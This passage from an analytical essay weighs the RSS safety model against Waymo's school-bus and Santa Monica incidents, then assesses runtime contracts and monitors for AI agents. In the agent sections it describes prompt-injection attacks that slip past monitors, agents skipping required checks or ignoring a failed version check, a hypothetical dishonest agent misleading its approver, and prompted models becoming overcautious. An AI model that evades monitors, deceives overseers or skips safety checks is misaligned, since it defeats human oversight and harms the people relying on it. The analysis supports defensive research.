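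Measurements alone do not settle the right value. The overview includes pedestrian speeds from a review of research, with an average of 1.8 metres per second and a maximum of 4.6 for jaywalkers in one study, and a maximum of 12.4 for running in others. A pedestrian five metres from the car's path would reach it in 2.8 seconds at 1.8 metres per second, 1.1 seconds at 4.6 and 0.4 seconds at 12.4. At the highest speed, the pedestrian would reach the path before a car with a response time of half a second had begun to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared as an example for pedestrians, and mention in a footnote that Usain Bolt's is about 3.1. Few people would want every car to allow for a sprinter like Bolt beside every road, so somebody has to decide how much slower a pedestrian the car may assume.

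The standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction and, as IEEE's *WG* acknowledges, doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A company could therefore comply with it by limiting the speed it assumes for pedestrians, and still have a car that fails to detect one. The overview's claim that only IEEE 2846 provides "a framework for acceptable risk" seems too strong, because the standard sets neither values nor pass marks.

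A later guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose values for a given situation and to check them by analysing how the safety model behaves with them (IEEE, 2024). This helps developers but doesn't specify who makes the final decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Koopman and colleagues recommend more work with government and standards organisations to balance safety against permissiveness. Until a regulator acts, carmakers largely make the choice, and they have a commercial interest in smooth, quick journeys.

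It would make sense for a public body to set the assumed limits on other people's behaviour, such as how hard they brake or how fast they step into the road, because these limits determine which risks the public has to bear. The car's own response time and minimum braking are properties of the machine, so the company can propose those values, but it should have to show by testing that the car achieves them in each set of conditions where it will drive.

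### Dietterich and Manheim on proofs in an open world

Manheim suggested in his post that safety be built in layers, with verified low-level software at the bottom, measured failure rates for the sensors above it, and the RSS rules on top. He regarded estimating the reliability of engineered parts as a solved problem, apart from deliberate attacks. A regulator can set a value for anything that engineers have thought of, but Tom Dietterich's reply to the post was about things they hadn't anticipated.

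Dietterich agreed that this approach works for parts such as brakes and engines, but doubted that it extends easily to perception. A perception system has to estimate its own uncertainty so that the car can be cautious. He considered this solved for ordinary noise in familiar conditions, but it is much harder when the car encounters something unlike anything in its training data. To detect a new kind of object, the system must represent it differently from familiar ones. Engineers can train the system on as much variety as possible, but Dietterich believed that they could not guarantee this separation for objects that nobody has seen yet.

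Prediction has the same problem. A model of how other cars move is little use for predicting the movements of toddlers, deer or kangaroos, or of new electric vehicles that go on sale next year. Dietterich concluded that it is impossible to prove safety in an open world, because the proof would require a perfect measure of the gaps in the system's knowledge. He also recommended the work of Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something an organisation must maintain by continually looking for anomalies and near misses. A proof completed before release cannot ensure that the company will still have enough staff to do this five years later.

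Manheim accepted the general claim but thought it didn't affect his narrower goal of building a car that doesn't cause accidents. He compared that goal to writing software without known kinds of security flaw. Such software cannot stop a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password, but it is still worth having, and programmers would make less progress if they had to solve both problems together.

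Manheim's comparison works well for reckless drivers and people who sabotage road signs, since these are separate sources of harm that a carmaker could reasonably leave to the law. It works less well for ice and unfamiliar objects, because handling them is part of the narrow task. A car that misjudges its grip, or doesn't recognise a trailer as a solid object, may run into the vehicle ahead, which is what the proof was supposed to prevent.

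Dietterich's argument rules out an unconditional proof and any guarantee that a car will detect when its assumptions have failed, but it doesn't show that they fail often. To be certain of safety, a car would have to recognise every gap in its knowledge. It can be safer than a human driver without doing that, and it will often respond sensibly to something new even when it fails to recognise it as new. Engineers can measure how often the assumptions fail, at least for the failures they know how to detect.

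The conditional proof is still useful because it rules out one cause of crashes. If the braking limits hold and the measurements are right, a correctly programmed car will not follow too closely. If it does hit the car ahead, investigators know that either one of a few assumptions was false or the software didn't follow the rule. But Manheim's case for the safety of a whole car also depends on reliable perception, which he supports with failure rates rather than a proof.

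## Is a driver who is never at fault a safe driver?

If every assumption behind the RSS proof is true (the tyres grip, the sensors are right and the software follows the rules), the proof shows that the car will not be responsible for a crash. It doesn't show that nobody will get hurt, whereas crash statistics count injuries whoever was responsible. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it is safe, because one judges safety by responsibility and the other by injuries.

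In September 2026 a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when another car moved into its lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury, according to the company's crash report (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). Under RSS the car behind is responsible, but Waymo's crash rate still includes the injury.

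A car can also break a rule without hurting anyone. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped briefly for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The car hit nobody, so the incident does not affect Waymo's injury rate.

Both measures miss some dangerous driving. If a car keeps braking for no good reason, the driver behind may have to keep braking too, until a third car hits the second. RSS deals with each nearby vehicle separately and doesn't require a car to prevent crashes between two others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) examines this gap by translating some RSS rules into deontic logic, a formal logic of obligations and permissions. In the paper's logic, failing to refrain from something you could avoid is the same as doing it.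 Since RSS allows a car not to refrain from helping to cause such a crash, it therefore allows the car to help cause it.

That crash can happen only if somebody else also breaks the rules, because drivers who kept a safe distance could stop in time. But people often follow too closely, and a careful driver would allow for that. Waymo's crash rate would not include the crash either, since nothing touched its car.

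### Causing accidents and having them

In the first version of his 2024 post, David Manheim wrote that if other cars follow the law, cars that obey RSS "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A critic, whom Manheim calls Oliver, said this was a total misrepresentation. He objected that the road might be slippery or the car might misread its layout, and that RSS didn't even mention pedestrians. Manheim replied that the RSS paper does cover pedestrians, and that he had claimed only that the car would not cause accidents. When the critic quoted his sentence back to him, Manheim accepted that he should have written "cause" instead of "have", and corrected it. He also added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, other illegal acts and freak events such as meteor strikes.

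The correction makes the claim much weaker. Anyone can check whether a car has had an accident, but whether it caused one depends on a definition of responsibility. The critic doubted that either of them really cared about responsibility, and thought the point of a formal proof was to show that certain outcomes are impossible.

Manheim answered that if safety meant that no harm could occur in any situation involving a system, the only safe AI would be a dictator powerful enough to control everything. In his view, people become safe around each other when each follows rules that limit foreseeable dangers. This is a good reply to someone who demands zero harm, but a weaker one to someone who compares crash rates and asks only whether the car is involved in less harm than the driver it replaces.

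### What the RSS paper requires around pedestrians

RSS does cover pedestrians, contrary to what the critic said. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give them a section with three worked examples. One is a pedestrian who crosses against a red light. In another, a pedestrian stands on a residential street, where pedestrians have priority. The researchers assume that she takes half a second to respond, during which she may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and that she then slows down at the same rate. She would move 25 centimetres while responding and another 25 while stopping, so a car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away from her while it makes its own proper response.

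In the third example, a pedestrian runs along a residential road at 10 kilometres per hour. Cars must not enter her path less than 15 metres ahead of her. If a car enters farther ahead than that and she runs into it, she is responsible. The 15-metre figure may be a mistake, since the settings from the previous example give a stopping distance of only about 5 metres.

After Manheim pointed to the paper, the critic called its treatment of pedestrians cursory and argued that it basically assumes they follow RSS too. The criticism is right about the no-crash theorem, which requires every road user to comply. It is only partly right about the car's duties, because the car has to brake for someone who steps out illegally if it has room to stop.

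The critic also suspected that a car could drive recklessly among pedestrians and still comply with RSS. Manheim cited the 50-centimetre rule in reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A car driving straight past a pedestrian can keep 50 centimetres away without slowing to walking pace. That distance is enough only if the pedestrian notices the car and stops almost at once, and a toddler may not. A strict regulator could fix this by choosing more cautious parameter values. But until we know those values, we can learn little about pedestrians' safety from a proof that a car obeys RSS.

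### Fault in code and in court

Another commenter on Manheim's post doubted that anyone could define fault precisely enough for a proof. If a saboteur pours oil on the road and a car skids, the saboteur is at fault. If the oil came from a lorry that tipped over, perhaps the lorry driver is. Nobody causes ice, but the city could have salted the road earlier. Blaming the car whenever it could have avoided the crash by acting differently would be too strict, since a sufficiently cautious car might have slowed down at a dangerous junction even after someone had removed the stop sign.

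Courts have the same difficulty, but they can wait for a case to arise and then hear evidence about it. Programmers have to write the rule in advance, and small differences in wording can have strange results. For example, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote the right-of-way rule as a duty not to drive through a junction unless everyone else has given way. If a car skids on a wet road and cannot avoid entering the junction, it can satisfy this rule only if everyone else gives way, so under their logic it has a duty to make them do so. The researchers rewrote the rule to avoid this, and left out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding other people's crashes, which they considered too vague to formalise.

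The commenter also worried about Mobileye's motives, and quoted a document from its website that proposes a "safety seal" to make products safer and protect carmakers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability assignment". Mobileye sells to carmakers, so it benefits if someone else is found at fault for a crash.

This doesn't make the rules wrong, and a precise rule can also count against a carmaker. If the car's records show that it braked late, the company can hardly argue that its driving was reasonable. The company's interest matters more in the choice of assumptions. If it may assume that hidden children stay hidden, it avoids blame for a whole class of injuries, which is another reason for a public body to choose the assumptions.

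### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The rule is clear and easy to follow, but Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly while the company was reporting far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped or slowed for a school bus, the software sometimes treated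 the car as blocking the bus and made it drive on to clear the road. The filing supports Missy Cummings's suggestion that a flawed update was responsible.

The first known incident was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

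The Austin school district had meanwhile counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would do so. Waymo declined the district's request. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed that its updated cars were better than human drivers at stopping for buses. Although the complaint was about a broken rule, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also cited a statistic about harm, that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

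The district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of the cars involved might not have received the fix yet, but that cannot explain the incidents in January.

The best documented of these happened on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on a four-lane road. Three cars driven by people passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and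 the car behind followed. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

School Bus Fleet's headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB had not yet determined a cause. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the preliminary account doesn't explain why, or why the software needed the assistant's help with a bus that had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms.

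In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Atlanta's public schools had recorded six incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can only issue citations for violations that somebody notices. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, while the reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

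### Were Waymo's cars worse than human drivers?

Waymo claims that its updated cars stop for school buses more reliably than people do. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations during the school year, nearly all of them by human drivers. If the total was 4,000, for example, and Waymo's cars committed 24, they would account for 0.6% of the violations. They would then have done worse than human drivers if they made up less than 0.6% of the traffic that met stopped buses. This seems likely in a city of Austin's size, so Koopman is probably right that Waymo did worse, at least before the update. The district could settle the question by using its cameras to count the cars that stopped as well.

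The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 violations. If we treat these as independent trials without a collision, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 12% on the chance of a collision per violation. A driver who hit a child once in every 100 illegal passes would have a 78% chance of illegally passing 25 buses without hitting anyone. Tracking injuries would therefore take far too long to reveal the danger, which counting violations revealed within weeks.

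RSS might not have prevented these incidents either. Its rules concern collisions, and the 2017 paper has no rule about school buses. A car that crept past a bus, ready to brake for any child it could see, might comply fully with RSS. However, engineers could easily write a separate contract requiring a car to stay stopped while a school bus is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. A runtime monitor enforcing that rule should have caught the fault in the August software, in which a car stopped for the bus and then prioritised getting out of the bus's way. It might not have helped on 12 January, because if the monitor had relied on the remote assistant's answer, it would not have applied the rule.

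### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed the road quickly, behind a large SUV. The empty Waymo was approaching at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

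Police said the child had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. By Waymo's account, the car reacted better than a good human driver would have, and the injury was probably less serious as a result.

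But the model compares drivers already travelling at 17 miles per hour, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026).

At 15 miles per hour instead of 17, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl, if she had appeared at the same distance and it had braked just as hard. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduces the square by 17² − 6², or 253, which is more than 15², or 225. The school's 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet before the point where the car hit her.

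RSS gives no single answer about how fast the car should have been going, because the speeds a car may assume for hidden road users under its limited-visibility rule depend on the place. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out. If the same assumption covers a child behind a queue of traffic, the Waymo had to brake only once it could see her. It did, so on that reading it was not responsible. Yet Mobileye uses a crowded school drop-off zone as the example in its public guide to the same rule, and observes that people drive extra cautiously there because children are unpredictable.

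A regulator could resolve this by requiring cars to allow for a running child near schools. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 7.4 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour, and about 3.5 metres from 10. To be sure of stopping for a child who appears 4 metres ahead, it could go no faster than about 11. That would be a reasonable speed outside a school at half past eight, but not past every parked car in the city. Where to require it depends on how much delay people will accept to prevent an injury. Injury statistics help with that decision because they show how often children run out.

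### What the law asks of a driver

The duty of care applies to each thing a driver does. Someone who has driven for twenty years without a crash can still be liable for running a red light and hitting a cyclist, and having caused less harm than the average driver is no defence. In this respect RSS is closer to tort law than crash statistics are. But people usually bring negligence claims only after someone has suffered harm, which is why traffic laws also punish dangerous acts that happen to hurt nobody.

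Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally", and driving legally means having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

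Waymo's crash figures are good evidence that its cars make roads safer, but weaker evidence that they match a careful and competent driver, because the human benchmark includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo's attentive-driver model in the Santa Monica case is a closer benchmark, but it would need to include a careful driver's choice of speed. RSS could help define careful driving if regulators chose its assumptions with places like schools in mind. The school-bus incidents bear directly on the legal test, which treats rule-keeping as something to measure. The share of stopped buses that the cars passed is a more relevant figure than violations per mile, which may look low because the cars drive millions of miles.

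Koopman thinks American states should be stricter about such violations. He argues that a person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, but Waymo had faced no discernible consequence from state regulators. He suggests something like the penalty points for human drivers, which could force a company to suspend operations or keep its cars out of certain conditions. One of his readers objected that nearly everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day, and that a few rare weaknesses may be worth accepting if driverless cars prevent many deaths and injuries overall.

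The reader's argument is strong against banning the cars altogether, but much weaker against the Austin school district's request, which would have taken them off the road for only a few hours on school days and kept most of the safety benefit. Some of the benefit would have been lost, because some passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who pass school buses too. Still, a company that knows its cars are breaking a rule that protects children should have to show that its fix works before it sends them back out at school times.

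## What formal contracts can guarantee about AI agents

A driverless car has to recognise a stopped bus before it can obey the school-bus rule. Many rules for AI agents are easier to enforce, because an agent affects the world through tool calls, and a runtime monitor can check each call before it runs. If an agent must never delete a customer's record without a backup, the monitor can check for a backup whenever the agent tries to delete a record, and block the command if there is none.

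This kind of guarantee concerns the monitor and the tools, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the language model. Hasuo's design for driverless cars likewise needs no proof about the complex controller that usually drives.

### What a contract contains

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts a method from software engineering called design by contract, in which each part of a program states what it needs and what it promises in return. An agent's contract has four parts:

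- Preconditions must hold before the agent starts.
- Invariants must hold in every state the agent reaches. One example is that it never reveals personal data.
- Governance rules limit what the agent may do, such as how much it may spend.
- Recovery rules set out what happens after a violation. For example, the software might prompt the model again and name the rule it broke.

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. An agent breaks the contract if it violates a hard rule even once. It may violate a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps.

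Other researchers draw up contracts differently. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract lists acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a contract limits the resources and time an agent may use, and the paper leaves rules about human approval to future work. Under the AgentBound system in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent's owner writes the rules and signs them cryptographically, which makes tampering detectable.

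Bhardwaj requires an agent to keep its contract only with a stated probability, because language models are unpredictable. Small failure rates add up over a long task. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of obeying its rules at each step, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. A monitor that blocks forbidden calls avoids this problem, but only for rules it can check exactly.

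### A purchasing agent with 500 euros

Suppose a clinic lets an agent buy supplies. The agent may spend at most €500, must get a manager's approval before paying, and may pay only listed suppliers. These instructions leave unclear whether the limit applies to each order or to the whole task, and whether the agent may pay €210 if the manager approved €180.

A precise contract has to answer them. Let payment number i send aᵢ euros to supplier sᵢ for order oᵢ. The monitor allows the payment only if it meets three conditions:

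- Budget: aᵢ > 0 and a₁ + a₂ + … + aᵢ ≤ 500.
- Approval: the manager has already approved this exact order, supplier and amount, and no earlier payment has used that approval.
- Supplier: sᵢ is on the list, which the agent cannot edit.

The agent can never spend more than €500 under this contract, because the total starts at zero, only payments change it, and the monitor allows a payment only if the new total is at most €500. This proof holds whatever the model does, but it assumes that the agent has no other way to spend money, that the payment tool charges exactly the amount in the call, and that the monitor handles one payment at a time. If two payments of €300 arrive together and the monitor checks each against a total of zero, it allows both and the agent spends €600.

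In a compliant run, the agent obtains approval for €180 of bandages from supplier A and pays, then does the same for €290 of thermometers from supplier B. A violating run might start the same way and continue with two more attempts:

| Proposed payment | Total if paid | Budget | Approval | Supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €180 to A | €180 | met | met | met | paid |
| €290 to B | €470 | met | met | met | paid |
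| €60 to A | €530 | broken | met | met | blocked |
| €30 to A | €500 | met | broken | met | blocked |

The third payment looks harmless by itself, since it is small, has been approved and goes to a listed supplier. The monitor blocks it because of the earlier payments. The agent then tries to buy half the order, which fits the budget, but the manager approved €60, not €30.

Suppose the clinic needs latex-free gloves. The agent misreads a product page and asks the manager to approve €320 of latex-free gloves from supplier A. The manager agrees, the agent pays, and ordinary latex gloves arrive. A patient with a latex allergy has a severe reaction. The payment still meets all three conditions. The clinic could add a rule that product codes must match a list of latex-free gloves, but someone would have to anticipate this kind of error first. A dishonest agent could also mislead the manager on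 purpose, and the monitor would record the same calls.

### Bhardwaj's experiments

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models. In the main experiment, each model acted as a financial adviser in 60 six-turn conversations. In half of them, the model saw the contract's rules and got a second attempt when a reply broke a soft rule. In the other half, it saw only the task. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged every reply against 12 rules.

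The contract made little difference to compliance with hard rules. The models satisfied 97.3% of them on average with the contract and 96.1% without it. But they averaged 6.15 soft violations per conversation with the contract and only 0.10 without it. Bhardwaj argues that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This doesn't fit the method, because the 0.10 comes from applying the same rules to recordings of the conversations without the contract. Either the models did worse with the contract, or the scoring differed between the two conditions. Six violations in six turns could also come from a single rule that failed on nearly every turn.

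Another experiment removed parts of the contract to see which ones mattered. For each of four models, three versions of the contract produced the same number of soft violations to two decimal places, although the paper describes the sessions as independent. Separate runs of a language model would be very unlikely to agree that closely by chance.

Bhardwaj also proves that an agent's "drift", a score for how far its behaviour has moved from the contract, settles around a fixed level if the score follows a particular random process. That assumption may not hold, because in 12-turn conversations GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then doubled by the last turn.

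These experiments provide little evidence about whether contracts prevent violations. The software logged hard violations without trying to correct them, and by default it only sends alerts about soft ones. It found every violation in a benchmark of 200 scenarios, but these were invented runs with the relevant facts already filled in. The benchmark therefore tests whether the code applies the rules as written.

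### VIGIL: checking a run with a logic solver

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from third parties. A skill's documentation may require the agent to check a file before passing it on, but usually nothing enforces this.

VIGIL first converts each tool call into a standard record of the action, its inputs, its output and whether it succeeded. A language model then translates the documentation into formal rules, for example that something never happens, or that one step happens only after another. A rule can require both steps to concern the same object, so that checking one file doesn't count as checking another. A logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true, then tests each rule against the record. If a proposed call would break a rule,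 VIGIL can block it and identify the problem. The clinic could write its supplier rule and a basic approval rule this way, but not its budget, because the rule language cannot add up amounts.

The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 hand-labelled recordings of agent runs. It caught 69 of the 72 runs that broke a rule and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 that didn't. AgentSpec and Progent, which judge each call as it comes, caught 34 and 40 respectively, with 12 and 47 false alarms. A language model that read whole runs caught 48, with 5 false alarms. Many of the violations were steps the agent had skipped, which are hard to spot from any single call.

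Nearly half of these runs contained a violation, but the share may be much lower in ordinary use. If one run in 100 broke a rule, VIGIL would raise about ten false alarms for every violation it caught, assuming the same error rates.

VIGIL's mistakes came from outside the solver. In one missed case, the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL received only the command that started the script. In one false alarm, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

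Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills, replacing external programs with harmless stand-ins. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one run, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a program was older than a certain version. The version check failed, but the agent carried on. Other problems lay in the instructions themselves. An Nvidia skill set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs after failures. Nvidia acknowledged the problem.

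### Contracts with assumptions about the surroundings

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, separate what an agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. For example, an agent that issues refunds may assume that a policy service gives it valid authorisations, and must keep refunds within the authorised limits. If the service fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

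Their system, ContrAgent, turns each contract into a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. Under the clinic's approval rule, for instance, an order would move from "not approved" to "approved" to "paid". Counters keep running totals, so the system could also handle the budget. When a call would break a contract, the monitor can block it, redirect the agent to a safe alternative or refer the decision to a person. The agent receives a short explanation and can try again.

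The researchers tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each area, some of which the procedures forbade:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
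| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. This is the main advantage of enforcing rules outside the model. However, completion of permitted tasks under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a monitor cannot make an agent more capable.

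The 98% shows that ContrAgent enforces the rules it has been given. It is much weaker evidence that people can write the right rules, because the contracts came from the same procedures that the benchmark used to score the results. When the researchers replayed recorded runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the shortfall almost entirely to behaviour that no contract covered. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so an independent test would be useful.

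### Does a strict check leave the agent useful?

David Manheim proposed a similar division of labour, in which a small piece of proven code restricts what a large learned system may output. The objection, as with driverless cars, is that such a check either blocks useful work or allows actions that nobody has proved safe.

The SOPBench results are good evidence against the first half of the objection. ContrAgent blocked almost nothing that the procedures allowed, since it intervened only when a call broke a stated rule. The prompted model became overcautious as the number of rules grew. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the model under ContrAgent completed all of them. But these procedures specified exactly what was allowed. An agent told to "improve our website" has no such list, and a monitor that allowed only actions someone had foreseen might well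 make it useless.

The second half of the objection is stronger. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%, but it used lists of legitimate recipients drawn partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of those succeeded through the agent's written answer alone. In the other 18%, the attacker steered the agent into a call whose details were all legitimate, like the clinic's order for the wrong gloves.

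*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) recommends blocking too many actions rather than too few when engineers must choose. A person can review a blocked action and allow it later, but nobody can recover leaked data. This is a sensible default for payments and deletions, but it is less convincing when delay does harm, for example if the clinic runs out of a medicine on a Saturday and the manager doesn't answer.

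### How far the comparison with RSS goes

The clinic's nearest equivalent to a safe following distance is its unspent budget. A program can check the current value of either one instantly, and checking at each step is enough to keep the whole run within the limit. An agent that makes one payment at a time can stop exactly at €500, but if the recorded total lags behind spending, agents need a margin, just as a car needs room to brake. Suppose five copies of the agent share the budget, and each can spend up to €50 before the shared total is updated. The monitor must then refuse new payments once the last known total exceeds €250, or all five could pay at once and break the limit. Many other rules have no equivalent of distance. For example, a confidential file doesn't become gradually more public before an agent publishes it.

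The proper response in RSS is usually to brake, and the proof works because a car that keeps its distance always has room to do so. Agents have several possible responses:

- Stop. Blocking a call prevents its effects, but stopping halfway can leave things worse than before. An agent might cancel the clinic's old supply contract and then find that it cannot pay for the new one.
- Undo. Li and colleagues suggest returning the agent's isolated workspace to an earlier checkpoint. This restores files but cannot recall an email.
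- Ask. Referring the decision to a person works if the task can wait and the person has accurate information.

Engineers would therefore have to show that, wherever a rule might stop the agent, at least one of these responses is available and leads to a safe outcome. For the supply contract, that could mean a rule against cancelling the old contract before the new one is in force. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* warns against letting software loosen a limit automatically after a violation, because an attacker could cause violations deliberately to get it loosened.

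RSS also relies on known dynamics, the laws of motion that predict how far a car will travel. The equivalent for an agent is an exact account of what each tool does. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) presents contracts for tools, covering what must be true before a call, what the call changes and what it must leave unchanged. For the tool refuel_data, the researchers found no statement of what should stay unchanged, so they had to decide that themselves.

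Engineers can read a tool's code, which makes its behaviour easier to specify than a tyre's grip on ice. Sometimes they can check every possible case. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models the rules on an agent's actions, budget and obligations as a system with 273 reachable states. Five properties hold in all of them, including that no tool runs without a permission token, and the checker caught all five deliberately broken versions. But such a model doesn't cover what happens after the tool runs. If an agent orders gloves for a clinic, for example, no formula predicts what happens to them after delivery, because that depends on the clinic's staff and patients.

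A monitor has an advantage over a car in sensing correctly because it reads the exact text of each call. It still depends on the software that records the calls, and it may not be able to predict what a call will do, as with the script that deleted a file. The clinic's monitor also relies on the manager to notice a bad order.

Replacing the manager with a second language model could make this worse. A second check helps much less if it misses the same things as the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task when one hands its work to the other. Two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Each copy failed on about 39% of tasks. These figures imply that both failed on about 37% of all tasks, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. Using a different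 model for the second agent reduced the overlap.

### Effects that rules can and cannot state

Contracts work best for effects that computers record exactly, such as how much money an agent spent, who can open a file and which rows a command deleted. Engineers can write limits on these effects with little ambiguity. But a precise rule may still matter very little. On another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues found that 97% to 99% of the successful runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

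Deception and bad advice are much harder to write rules for. Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the agent has reason to believe and what the reader will conclude, so the same words can be honest in one conversation and misleading in another. Bad financial advice may look sound for years. A contract can cover deception or bad advice only through something a program can check. For example, Bhardwaj mentions a rule requiring an agent's tone score to be at least 0.7, but another program has to produce that score. A monitor can enforce the threshold perfectly and still let a rude reply through if its score is too high.

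Xiao and colleagues found the same limit when they used contracts to detect unsafe behaviour in 571 recorded agent runs. Of the runs their system flagged, 97% were unsafe, but it missed 13% of the unsafe runs. In the runs it missed, the danger depended on what the words meant.

Exact rules can still limit some of the damage from an agent's mistakes. A clinic could require its agent to attach the supplier's product page to every approval request, so that the manager can check it for the word "latex". A bank could forbid its advice agent from moving money. Neither rule makes an agent honest or its advice good.

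### Guaranteed safe AI

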